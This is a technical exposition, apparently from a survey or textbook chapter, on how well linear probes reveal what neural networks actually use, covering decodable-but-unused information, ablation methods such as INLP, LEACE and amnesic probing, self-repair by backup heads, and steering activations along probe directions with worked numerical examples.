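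## Why a network carries information it does not use

Activations can hold information that no later part of the network uses. Training adjusts the weights to reduce errors in the output, so if part of an activation never affects the output, training does not directly strengthen or remove it. A residual stream with thousands of dimensions also has plenty of room for it. *Weights to Code* (2026) gives a clear example from a type of transformer whose computation researchers can trace exactly. In a model for the bitwise AND operation, one attention head produces an output that no later component takes as input.

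### Properties that come with the input

An input has many properties that the task does not require, and a network's activations encode some of them. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this on natural language inference, the task of classifying whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it, or neither. They selected 69,652 training pairs in which the main verbs of both sentences were in the past tense. Tense never varied in these pairs, so it could not help predict the answer. They trained some sentence encoders on these pairs and others on an equally large sample with mixed tenses. They then trained a small nonlinear probe to distinguish past from present tense using the encoders' sentence vectors. They repeated the experiment with pairs in which every subject, or every object, was singular.

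The table shows probe accuracy in per cent for a recurrent encoder that averages its activations over the sentence. Guessing would give 50%.

| Property | Property varies in training | Property constant in training |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Subject number | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| Object number | 76.1 | 75.5 |

The probe could not have done this by memorising words, because the words that carried the property in its test set did not occur in its training set. Most of the information came from the pretrained word vectors that the encoders started with, and training on inference mostly preserved it. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, the probe's accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%.

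A network also has no opportunity to learn to ignore a property that never varies in training. Ravichander and colleagues avoided this problem in a second experiment, where the task was to say whether two strings of the letters "a" and "b" began with the same letter. They inserted a "c" into a random half of the strings. The "c" was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could still detect it well above chance. Smaller encoders retained less information about it, as one would expect if irrelevant information survives in spare capacity.

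Information can also persist as a by-product of something the network does need. Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, trained small networks to predict the next state of simulated physical systems. A pendulum's state consists of its angle θ and its angular velocity ω, and its energy, for unit mass and length, is

H = ½ω² − g cos θ

where g is the strength of gravity. The next state depends only on θ and ω, so a network that has both does not need the energy as well. A linear probe nevertheless recovered the energy from the hidden layer with an R² of 1.00. Liao and Cao then replaced the activation's value along the probe direction with its value for a different state. The resulting change in the prediction had a correlation of −0.01 with the difference in energy.

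They also report that the same direction becomes "load-bearing" when the objective rewards energy, with a correlation of 0.97. But in that test, the output came from a new component that they trained on the frozen activations to predict a quantity equivalent to energy. This shows that something else could use the direction, but the original network still doesn't. Such by-products also aren't always easy to decode. In a network that predicted the motion of a wave, a linear probe for energy reached an R² of only 0.13.

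By-products can make a network appear to follow a textbook method. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained transformers to find the digit at position D when a number N is written in base B. The standard formula is

⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The transformers were right 99.8% of the time. At the token for D, linear probes recovered B^D with an R² of 1.00 and N/B^D with 0.96, while regressions on the raw values of N, B and D reached only 0.25 and 0.50. It would be natural to infer that the network computes these quantities one after the other and passes the result on.

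To test this, Darade and Thorat replaced what the output positions read from the token for D with what those positions would have read on another input. The answer never changed when the other input differed only in N or only in B, but when it differed only in D, the model gave the other input's answer 99.8% of the time. The output positions therefore took D from that token and did not use its other information. Much of that other information was already decodable before training, presumably because even random layers mix N, B and D.

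### What earlier steps leave behind

Because layers add to the residual stream, an intermediate result stays there after the network has used it, unless a later layer cancels it. This may explain part of the result in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, which studied two-layer models on nested brackets of 20 or more types. To close a bracket correctly, a model needs the type of the most recent bracket still open, known as the top of the stack. Depth is the number of brackets still open, so in the sequence ([{}]) the depth after each bracket is 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0. Probes could decode the top of the stack, the depth, and the distance between brackets in the tree that the nesting forms.

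Their effects on accuracy differed greatly. Blocking attention from each closing bracket to its partner reduced accuracy on widely separated pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking attention to a random position reduced it by 1.4 points. Removing the depth direction from the residual stream had no effect, and neither did removing a two-dimensional subspace that encoded distance, even though removing a random subspace of the same size reduced accuracy by 20 points on average.

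The models may still use depth or distance at an earlier stage. The probes read the output of the last layer, after attention has already found the matching bracket. Removing the probe's directions from the vectors that determine the attention weights reduced the share of attention on the correct bracket by 0.78 to 0.89. Removing any 8 to 32 dimensions from a 64-dimensional model might disrupt attention, but the result at least suggests that the network uses this information earlier and that it then remains in the output unused.

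The choice of which behaviour to measure matters too. The paper measured whether models chose the right type of closing bracket. But its training sequences had a maximum depth, at which the next bracket had to be a closing one. A model could use depth to predict this, and the reported accuracy would not show it.

A probe could read the top of the stack from the residual stream with 100% accuracy, but removing the probe's direction did far less damage than blocking attention. The output layer receives only this final activation, so the activation must encode the bracket's type in a way the output layer uses. The ablation evidently left much of that encoding intact.

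### Two copies, only one of which is read

A small example shows how this can happen. Let a property y be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let an activation contain two noisy copies of it:

h₁ = y + noise with standard deviation 0.1

h₂ = y + noise with standard deviation 1

The noise is normally distributed and independent. Later layers ignore h₁ and output the sign of h₂, which is right 84% of the time. For a probe that sees both copies, the log-odds that y is +1 are

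2h₁/0.1² + 2h₂/1² = 200h₁ + 2h₂

With enough data, logistic regression finds these weights. The probe is almost never wrong, and it relies almost entirely on the clean copy of y, which the network ignores. Moving the activation one unit along the probe direction changes h₂ by only 0.01, so the output hardly ever changes. Removing the direction has a similarly small effect on h₂. Someone who ran these tests might conclude that the network does not use y, but it ignores only the clean copy, and its output depends on nothing but y and noise.

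A mass-mean probe weights both copies equally, because the average activation is (1, 1) when y is +1 and (−1, −1) when y is −1. It is right 98% of the time, slightly less often than logistic regression, but moving one unit along its direction changes h₂ by 0.71, about 70 times as much as moving one unit along the logistic-regression direction. This could be why Marks and Tegmark's mass-mean direction changed Llama-2's answers much more than their logistic-regression direction did, even though the two probes were similarly accurate.

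Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, found something similar in six open-weight models that count identical items. A linear probe could read the count at the final token of the prompt, but changing the coordinate it read left the answer unchanged at nearly every layer they tried. Replacing the whole final-layer activation with one from another prompt transferred the first token of that prompt's answer, even when they reset the count coordinate to its original value. At the final token, the models therefore encode the answer in other directions, which they also use when they copy or look up a number. However, shifting the count coordinate at all the item positions in the middle layers did change the answer in three of the six models.

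*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that, in models that solve Sudoku puzzles and mazes, removing the directions that probes used to decode properties had about as little effect as removing random directions, while changing the full state had a large effect. The models may not use the decoded properties, or they may use them through directions that the probes did not pick out.

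Redundancy can hide a network's use of information even when the network uses every copy, because changing one copy leaves the others intact. Liao and Cao saw signs of this when they varied the width of the pendulum network and again trained a component to predict energy. When they increased the width from 16 to 64 hidden units, the correlation between the energy they swapped in along one direction and the change in the output fell from 0.70 to 0.19, while the probe's R² stayed at 0.98. They attribute the fall to wider networks spreading the energy over more directions. Removal methods that delete more directions after the first address part of this problem.

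### An output layer that misses the information

A language model's output layer gives each token v a score, called a logit, equal to h · w_v, where h is the final activation and w_v is a weight vector for that token. The choice between "is" and "are" therefore depends only on h · (w_is − w_are). Information in directions perpendicular to w_is − w_are cannot affect the choice at that step, even if a probe can easily read it.

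*Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models* (Peng and Nuchged, 2026) applies this to models that classify a recording as one of four emotions. Four scores have three independent differences, so only a three-dimensional part of the final activation can directly affect which option scores highest. Across ten combinations of model and dataset, the models' answers were right 47% of the time, while a linear probe on the activation at the same token was right 75% of the time.

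Part of this gap comes from bias in the model's scores rather than from missing directions. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a two-class example. Suppose a model always scores the first class 0, and scores the second −2 when the first is correct and −1 when the second is correct. The model always picks the first class, but the second class's score perfectly identifies the correct one. Peng and Nuchged found a milder version of this bias. Correcting for each model's average preference among the options, without using labels, improved accuracy in all ten cases.

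For one model, Phi-4-MM, most of the gap between its answers and the probe remained. On one dataset, 28% of its answers were correct, while the best linear rule based on its four scores reached 35% and the probe reached 72%. Peng and Nuchged also found that a probe could decode emotion in new speakers from directions that the output layer does not read. Swapping these directions between recordings in an earlier layer usually had little effect on the answer.

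A network may also carry information that its output layer has not yet learned to read. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested Pythia-6.9B at different points in its training, using sentences like "The keys to the cabinet", where the model should prefer "are" to "is". About 0.4% of the way through training, a probe could tell almost perfectly whether the subject was singular or plural, while the model's preference between the verbs was at chance. The model's internal state separated singular from plural, but not along the direction the output layer uses to choose between the two verbs, which is the difference between their output weights. In small models that He and colleagues trained, a higher learning rate for the output layer closed a similar gap sooner. The gap was mostly confined to early training. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) tracks a related delay between when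 a direction becomes readable and when editing it changes the model's answer.

The most striking cases in fully trained models involve counting. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) reports that when seven models miscounted a list, a linear probe at the answer position still recovered the true count 85% to 96% of the time, compared with 11% to 26% for always guessing the most common count. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) found that the count was easier to decode in the condition where models answered wrongly. The wrong answer became fixed only 85% to 93% of the way through the layers.

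Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, attributes such failures to the output layer. Probes recovered counts with an R² above 0.99, but their directions were almost perpendicular to the output weights for digits, with cosines of at most 0.032. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because two random directions in the 4,096 dimensions of Garcia's main model would also be nearly perpendicular, typically with a cosine of about 0.016. The probes also read activations at the words being counted, whereas the output layer reads only the final token's activations after the last layer.

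Garcia's repairs suggest two separate problems. Retraining the output weights for nine digits raised accuracy from 14% to 61% when the model had to pick a digit, so some information about the count must reach the final token. But with the same repair, the model scored 0% when it could write anything. Fine-tuning the attention layers, which move information between tokens, raised accuracy in free generation from 7% to 83%.

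### Probe scores and performance across models

If models used what probes decode, we might expect models with better probe scores to perform better. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested this for grammar in 32 language models in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*. They trained three kinds of linear probe to recover which words in a sentence depend on which. They then took pairs of sentences that differ in one point, such as "donate" versus "donates" after a plural subject, and measured how often each model gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability.

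None of the three probe scores significantly predicted overall accuracy, and the best accounted for about 5% of the variation between models. Among 13 grammatical phenomena, a probe score significantly predicted accuracy on only one, the agreement of words like "themselves" with what they refer to. Even that may be a coincidence, because a control probe for word similarity also predicted accuracy on one phenomenon. Agarwal and colleagues also compared the probe's success at finding the crucial link in each sentence, such as the one between subject and verb, with the model's success on that sentence. For most models, the two matched only 40% to 60% of the time in three of four difficult sets.

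These are good reasons not to use a probe score to predict grammatical ability. But Agarwal and colleagues changed nothing inside the models, so their negative result does not pre-empt the question of whether models use what the probes find, although the researchers write that it does. The 32 models' overall accuracies also lay in a narrow range, roughly 78% to 86%. If all of them relied on sentence structure to a similar degree, a probe score would have little variation to predict.

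Liao and Cao compared probing with intervention in twelve models trained on a task with a misleading shortcut. A probe recovered the relevant property from every model with an R² of 1.00, so probing could not distinguish them. Their deployment gap, a score based on swapping the property's value, correlated at +0.97 with accuracy on data where the shortcut failed. The models fell into two groups of six. One had an average gap of about −0.13 and an accuracy of 0.14, and the other had a gap of about +0.66 and an accuracy of 1.00. With two groups so far apart, a correlation near 1 is almost guaranteed. The result shows that the intervention can separate models that rely on a shortcut from models that don't, but not that it can rank models in between.

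### Weak probes on activations that matter

A network can also use information that linear probes decode poorly. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* studies a transformer that counts objects, using an image of two objects and a copy with one erased. In the middle layers, the experimenters replaced the remaining object's activation in the one-object image with the same object's activation from the two-object image. The model's answer changed from one to two. Since the object was the same in both images, its activation must have carried some information about the rest of the image, but linear probes on such activations predicted the total poorly.

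In the final layers, the probes decoded the total from the same positions with over 90% accuracy, but moving the activations no longer changed the answer. By then, attention had apparently stopped carrying information from the objects to the summary token, which the model uses to produce its answer.

Tests with more objects suggest why the middle-layer probes did badly. When the original image had three objects and the copy only one, moving that object's activation raised the answer from one to two but never to three. The activation seems to shift the count in the right direction without encoding the exact total. A probe for the exact total can therefore fail on activations the model uses to answer.

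## Removing the decoded information

If a model relies on some information in its activations, deleting that information should change its behaviour. Researchers test this by ablation: they remove the information partway through the network and run the later layers on what is left. For instance, a model that uses grammar to predict words should predict worse once its activations no longer distinguish nouns from verbs. But removing one property and nothing else is hard. Ablation can miss a property the model uses if some of the information remains, or make an unused property look essential if it removes other information too.

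### Projecting out one direction

Let w be a probe direction, scaled to length 1. The simplest ablation subtracts the part of each activation that lies along it:

h′ = h − (w · h) w

Since w · w = 1, the new score w · h′ is w · h − w · h = 0 for every input, so the probe can no longer distinguish between inputs. The part of h perpendicular to w is unchanged.

Setting w · h to 0 may be an odd choice. Suppose it is about 4 for true statements and 6 for false ones. Setting it to 0 then makes every statement look more strongly true than any real statement did. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) puts all such edits on one scale of dose, where 1 is the original signal, 0 is the midpoint between a statement and its opposite, and −1 is the opposite's value. In this example, projection gives true statements a dose of 5 and false ones a dose of −5. Replacing w · h with its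 average, 5, would give both a dose of 0.

One projection also seldom removes all the information that a linear probe can find. If Δ is the difference between the average activations of the two classes, the projection leaves a difference of Δ − (w · Δ) w. This is zero only if w is parallel to Δ, which a logistic-regression direction usually isn't. In the earlier example of an activation with a clean and a noisy copy of one property, projecting out that direction removes the clean copy and leaves the noisy one almost unchanged.

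### Iterative nullspace projection and LEACE

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains a linear probe, projects the probe's directions out of the activations, and repeats this until a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common label. A probe for K labels has K weight vectors, so each round can remove K directions. With dozens of labels and many rounds, INLP can delete most of the activation.

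*LEACE* (2023) shows that much less is necessary. It proves that no linear probe can beat a constant guess exactly when every class has the same average activation. One direction follows from Jensen's inequality. The usual training losses are convex in the probe's score, so a probe's average loss on a class is at least its loss at the class's average score. If all classes have the same average activation, a linear probe also gives them the same average score, and it can do no better than giving every example that score.

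Many edits equalise the class averages. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the activations least, in mean squared distance:

r(h) = h − W⁺ P W (h − μ)

Here μ is the average activation. The matrix W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, P picks out the directions that correlate with the labels, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. For a yes-or-no property, this removes a single direction. *MidSteer* (2026) shows that plain projection is the special case where the activations already average zero and vary equally in all directions.

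The guarantee covers only linear probes trained with the losses that researchers use for them. Two classes with the same average can still differ in spread, which a nonlinear probe or a later layer of the network could detect. The paper conjectures that no practical method can make a property undetectable to every nonlinear function without destroying other information.

Even a linear score can remain informative after erasure. Suppose all false statements now score 0, while 90% of true ones score 1 and the other 10% score −9. Both averages are 0, so the guarantee holds. But the AUROC is 0.9, and if half the statements are true, a cut-off at 0.5 classifies 95% of them correctly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes this point about AUROC. It also distinguishes erasure over a whole dataset from erasure within each class of the main task. For example, the average activations for biographies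 of men and women could be equal overall but differ among biographies of nurses.

### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues used INLP to test which grammatical properties BERT uses to predict words. They removed each property from the final layer's activations, which have 768 numbers, and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. BERT's accuracy before any removal was 94%. All figures except the number of directions are percentages.

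| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy, property removed | Word accuracy, random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
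| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Elazar and colleagues conclude that BERT uses the first four properties. The evidence is good for part of speech, because removing it did far more damage than the control. The evidence is weak for grammatical relations, because the control, which deleted 738 random directions, did nearly as much damage.

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of information that a probe can decode but the model does not use. Probes identified them about 25 points more accurately than guessing the most common label, yet removing them from BERT's final activations did not lower its word-prediction accuracy. However, only the output layer comes after those activations, so this shows at most that the output layer does not use phrase boundaries. BERT's input also included the words it was predicting. When Elazar and colleagues hid each word, accuracy was about 58%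 before removal, and removing phrase boundaries lowered it by 1 to 2 points. In that setting, accuracy fell more when they removed phrase boundaries from middle layers than from other layers.

They also report that a property's probe accuracy did not correlate with its importance to word prediction (p = 0.87). This result depends on how one measures a probe's success. The named-entity probe has the highest accuracy, but 86% of words carry the same label, so it gains only 7 points over guessing. When the six properties are ranked by the probe's gain over guessing, the rank correlation with the loss in word-prediction accuracy is 0.77. That isn't significant with six properties either, and it may arise only because properties with many labels are hard to guess and also require INLP to remove many directions. The phrase boundaries are better evidence that probe accuracy can be a poor measure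 of how much the model uses a property.

### How a used property can look unused

Later layers can rebuild what an ablation removes. Elazar and colleagues removed the 12-tag version of part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers and trained new probes on the layers above. These probes lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. The later layers presumably recovered the tags from nonlinear traces or from the surrounding words. *LEACE* describes a remedy, concept scrubbing, which erases the property at every layer in turn and fits each eraser to activations that the earlier erasers have changed.

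Another part of the network may also take over. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that ablating one attention layer of a language model caused another layer to compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that might be expected to encourage such redundancy. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found such self-repair in several model families when they ablated single attention heads. The repair was usually partial, varied greatly between prompts, and sometimes overcorrected.

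In a well-studied case, three attention heads in GPT-2 Small copy "Mary" to the output when the model is given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model prefers the right name over the wrong one by 2.57 logits, and that ablating all three heads lowers this preference by only 0.28. This small drop understates the heads' importance, because eight backup heads compensated for their loss. Ablating both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

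Gong and colleagues prove that measurements on the intact model can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. Their method therefore measures each head's effect with the three main heads in place and again with them removed, then ranks heads by how much the effect grows. It identified the eight backups with an AUROC of 0.94, against 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage did not reveal the backups. The method requires knowing the main heads in advance.

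Ahmad and colleagues dispute that such components are dormant. They argue that most of them constantly oppose the component they seem to replace, so that ablating it releases the opposition. In four language models that judged statements true or false, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the answer. Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal λ in these neurons from 1 (normal) to −1 (the opposite answer's value) and measured how much each of 81 later neurons and directions contributed to the right answer. For 68 of them, the contribution changed steadily with the dose:

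contribution = own + γλ

A component that switched on only when the signal disappeared would have produced a bend instead. In 52 cases γ was negative, meaning the component had an opposing effect.

A counterweight makes an ablation misleading as a measure of a neuron's direct contribution, but not of its overall effect. Suppose a neuron adds 3 to the score for the right answer and, in response, a later counterweight subtracts 1. Ablating the neuron removes both changes, so the score falls by 2, which is the neuron's overall effect but less than its direct contribution of 3. Backup copies are a more serious problem, because ablating a part the model normally relies on may change nothing.

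### How an unused property can look used

Removing one property damages any other property that correlates with it. Imagine a network that judges whether a review is positive. Let m be +1 for positive reviews and −1 for negative ones, and let p be +1 for long reviews and −1 for short ones. The two have a correlation of 0.8, so they match in 90% of reviews. The activation has two numbers,

h₁ = m + noise

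h₂ = p + noise

where the noise is independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5. The network outputs the sign of h₁, which is right 97.7% of the time, and ignores length completely.

Now remove length. To hide it from linear probes, the edit must leave nothing that correlates with p. A combination a h₁ + b h₂ has a covariance with p of 0.8a + b, which is zero only if b = −0.8a. The network's first number therefore becomes a multiple of

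h₁ − 0.8h₂

When length and sentiment match, this is 0.2m plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.64, and its sign is right only 62% of the time. When they differ, it is 1.8m plus the same noise, and its sign is nearly always right. Overall accuracy falls from 97.7% to 66%, even though the network never used length.

A more precise eraser would not help, because this result follows from the guarantee itself. LEACE and a projection along the difference in averages both produce it. The random control would not expose the mistake either, since removing a random direction in a space of hundreds of dimensions would barely change h₁. In a second control, Elazar and colleagues give the true labels of the removed property back to the model and retrain its output layer. If accuracy recovers, they attribute the damage to the missing property. But here, adding 0.8p to the damaged number restores accuracy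 to 94%, so an unused property would also pass this control.

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, show that the same thing happens with INLP. They prove that a probe trained to separate two classes by the widest possible margin can put weight on features of the main task even when the property's own features separate the classes perfectly. This happens if the task features also predict the property's label for the examples nearest the boundary, because using them widens the margin. INLP then projects out a direction that partly encodes task features.

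To test this on real text, they trained classifiers on data in which the unwanted property never varied, so the classifiers could not have learned to use it. One classifier judged whether a sentence contradicts another, and the unwanted property was the presence of words like "never". Removing that property with INLP should not have affected the classifier's accuracy, but accuracy eventually fell to chance whenever the property and the task label were correlated in the data used for removal. The accuracy of two tweet classifiers fell below 60%. Someone using amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded that all three classifiers relied on the removed property.

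Stopping the removal early does not solve the problem. On synthetic sentences whose length matched the task label 80% of the time (a correlation of 0.6), accuracy began to drop at the seventh removal step. By then, changing a sentence's length moved the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, although the classifier had not depended on length before INLP. Removal also creates a new dependence in the reviews example, where the output afterward is the sign of h₁ − 0.8h₂.

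Fitting the eraser to data in which the two properties are independent avoids this error. If the positive and negative reviews each included equal numbers of long and short ones, h₁ would not correlate with length, and LEACE would remove only h₂. This requires the researcher to know which properties to balance.

### Removing a property or replacing it

In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) measure both kinds of error directly, using separate probes trained on unedited activations. Completeness is how fully an edit changes the target property, and selectivity is how little it changes other properties. (Hewitt and Liang use "selectivity" for a different quantity.) Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two, so an edit that does badly on either has low reliability.

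Their test case was BERT's choice between singular and plural verbs in sentences like "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door". The target property was the number of the subject, "boy", and the other property was the number of the nearby noun, "keys". They compared removal with counterfactual edits, which change singular to plural or the reverse. These are the final-layer results for the most reliable setting of four of the six methods:

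| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | Removes | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Removes | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep | Reverses, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Reverses, nonlinear | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

AlterRep uses the same probes as INLP, but pushes the activation across their boundaries instead of projecting it onto them. It was the most reliable method in the last three layers, while nonlinear edits were more reliable in the first nine.

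The removal methods could have scored low on completeness even if little information survived. A removal counts as complete only if the probe gives singular and plural a probability of ½ each. If the probe predicted "singular" with certainty for every edited activation, completeness would be 0, even though its predictions carried no information. Canby and colleagues suspect that the probes fail because erased activations are unlike their training data, since no English sentence has a subject that is neither singular nor plural. The model's later layers were not trained on such activations either, which is a reason to prefer counterfactual edits.

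They also found that more reliable edits changed BERT's behaviour more. AlterRep, which reverses a property instead of removing it, lowered BERT's accuracy from 98.6% to almost zero. Its effect is larger than that of removal partly because reversing a property can make every answer wrong, whereas removing it should make the model guess between two verbs and be right about half the time.

### What a sound ablation reports

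The control that removes random directions is informative only if it disturbs the activations as much as the real removal does. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of Elazar and colleagues' experiments. BERT's accuracy started at 94.1% and fell to the following levels:

| Property | INLP | Random control for INLP | LEACE | Random control for LEACE |
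|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7 | 4.7 | 86.8 | 93.7 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 14.6 | 4.9 | 71.0 | 94.0 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 73.0 | 90.2 | 90.2 | 94.0 |

With INLP, random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of the three properties. With LEACE, targeted removal did more damage for all three, but the apparent importance of grammatical relations fell from 85 points to 7.

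Neither control was well matched. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues hid the words to be predicted, INLP removed 738 directions for grammatical relations, but many of these overlapped, so the number of independent directions in the data fell by only 425. Removing 738 random directions eliminates far more independent directions, because random directions hardly overlap. The control for LEACE moved the activations less than LEACE did. The average cosine between an activation before and after the edit was 0.97 for the control and 0.89 for LEACE. A fair control would match both the number of independent directions removed and the distance the activations move.

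Researchers should also report how well new linear and nonlinear probes can still decode the property after the removal, including in later layers where the model might have rebuilt it. Without this, unchanged behaviour is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the property. If the property correlates with something the task needs, researchers should also train the probes within each class of the task.

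Effects on other abilities help show whether the removal was specific. In one test, *LEACE* erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies until a linear probe could only guess it. Accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The kinds of words a model gets wrong can also be informative. When Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from the activations of hidden words, accuracy fell from 78% to 4% on conjunctions but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. This makes sense if grammar nearly determines a word like "and" but does little to narrow down which noun is hidden.

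Finally, the model should still produce sensible output. *LEACE* tested concept scrubbing by removing part of speech from every layer of seven language models and measuring their loss in bits per byte. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73, while removing random directions left it at 0.69. The paper takes the results for all seven models as strong evidence that language models rely on part of speech. But the loss of the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model rose from 0.62 to 3.20, which is worse than the 2.66 it would get by guessing each token from its overall frequency. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information should still be able to match that guess, so the erasure probably damaged much else in Pythia.

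## Pushing activations along the probe's direction

Ablation tests what a model does when its activations lack a property. Steering tests what it does when the property takes a different value. The researcher picks a direction v, adds a multiple of it to an activation h,

h′ = h + αv

and lets the later layers run on h′. The strength α sets the size of the push and whether it goes forwards or backwards along v. If the model uses a direction for truth, pushing a false statement towards "true" should make the model treat it as true, and pushing a true one the other way should do the reverse. This prediction is more specific than the one ablation tests. Almost any damage can lower a model's accuracy, but few changes turn one particular answer into another. The difficulty lies in choosing v and α.

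### Reading directions and writing directions

The obvious choice for v is the probe direction, but the best direction for reading a property need not be the best for changing it. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers,

x₁ = s + n

x₂ = n

where s is the signal and n is something unrelated, and the two are independent with a variance of 1 each. Half of the variance of x₁ comes from n, so x₁ alone is a poor guide to s. But x₁ − x₂ equals s exactly, so the best linear decoder is w = (1, −1). It gives x₂ as large a weight as x₁, even though x₂ carries no signal, because it needs x₂ to cancel n.

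Adding w to the activation raises x₁ by 1 and lowers x₂ by 1. The result is the activation the network would have if s were 2 higher and n were 1 lower. If later layers use n for some other purpose, that behaviour changes too. If they read s from x₁ alone, their input rises by only 1, instead of the 2 that the change in s alone would produce. Adding (2, 0) avoids both problems, because s affects only x₁.

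The example comes from brain imaging. In Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, x₁ and x₂ are measurement channels and n could be a heartbeat. They call w a filter, and the direction in which the signal moves the data, here (1, 0), a pattern. Someone building a brain–computer interface needs a good filter, but a surgeon deciding where to cut needs the pattern. For a single signal, they show how to calculate the pattern a from the filter:

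a = Σw / Var(w · x)

Σ is the covariance matrix of the data. In the example its rows are (2, 1) and (1, 1), so Σw = (2 − 1, 1 − 1) = (1, 0). The variance of w · x is 1, so dividing Σw by it gives the pattern (1, 0), as expected.

For a yes-or-no property, the covariance between the activations and the label points along the difference between the two class averages. This difference is therefore a pattern, while logistic regression finds a filter. Besides unread copies, this is another possible reason why Marks and Tegmark's mass-mean direction changed Llama-2's answers much more than their logistic-regression direction did.

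Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a whole range of directions between the two:

w_λ ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Δμ is the mean difference, Σ_W is the within-class covariance and I is the identity matrix. A small λ corrects for correlated variation, as a good filter does, and a large λ brings w_λ close to Δμ. They measured truthfulness and sentiment in a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model. For a fair comparison, they set the strength of each direction so that all the directions changed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount.

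In all six combinations of model and property, probes did best with λ near the average within-class variance per dimension, where their AUROC was 0.96 to 0.98. Steering did best with λ at 10 to 316 times that value. The mean difference was a much worse probe, with an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.89. For truthfulness, though, the best probe direction moved the model's answers only 21% to 64% as far as the mean difference did. For sentiment, the best probe direction steered about as well as the mean difference, and directions between the two steered 27% to 56% better. Most of that advantage disappeared when the texts used to find the directions matched the texts used for steering.

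The choice between the logistic-regression and mean-difference directions sometimes hardly matters. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) found that the two directions for compassion had a cosine of 0.98 or 0.99 in two models. For honesty in the Qwen model, where the classes overlapped more, the cosine was 0.80. The paper suggests preferring logistic regression when classes overlap like this, because it separates them better. That is a good reason to use logistic regression for decoding, but Sadeghi and Becker's results favour the mean difference for steering.

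### Editing the board in Othello

Othello-GPT, a small transformer that predicts legal moves from a list of earlier ones, is the clearest case of successful steering. A move in Othello is legal only if it traps opposing discs, so changing one disc can change which moves are legal, and the rules determine exactly how.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, used a nonlinear probe to edit the board. Such a probe has no single direction, so they followed its gradient:

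x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

L is the probe's loss when the correct answer is the new board, the one the researchers want the network to represent. They move the activation in steps until the probe decodes the new board from it. They then take the network's N highest-ranked moves, where N is the number of legal moves on the new board, and count the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves missing from them.

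Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, got similar results with a simpler method. A linear probe works when squares are labelled "mine", "yours" or "empty". The researchers added the probe's direction for the desired state to the residual stream at every layer. The table shows the average number of errors per case, judged against the edited board.

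| Edit | Method | Errors without the edit | Errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc, board reachable in play | Nonlinear probe | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Flip a disc, board unreachable in play | Nonlinear probe | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Flip a disc | Linear probe direction | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc | Linear probe direction | 2.73 | 0.02 |

By this definition, every illegal move included means a legal one is left out, so any case with errors has at least two. An average of 0.12 errors per case therefore means that at least 94% of cases had none.

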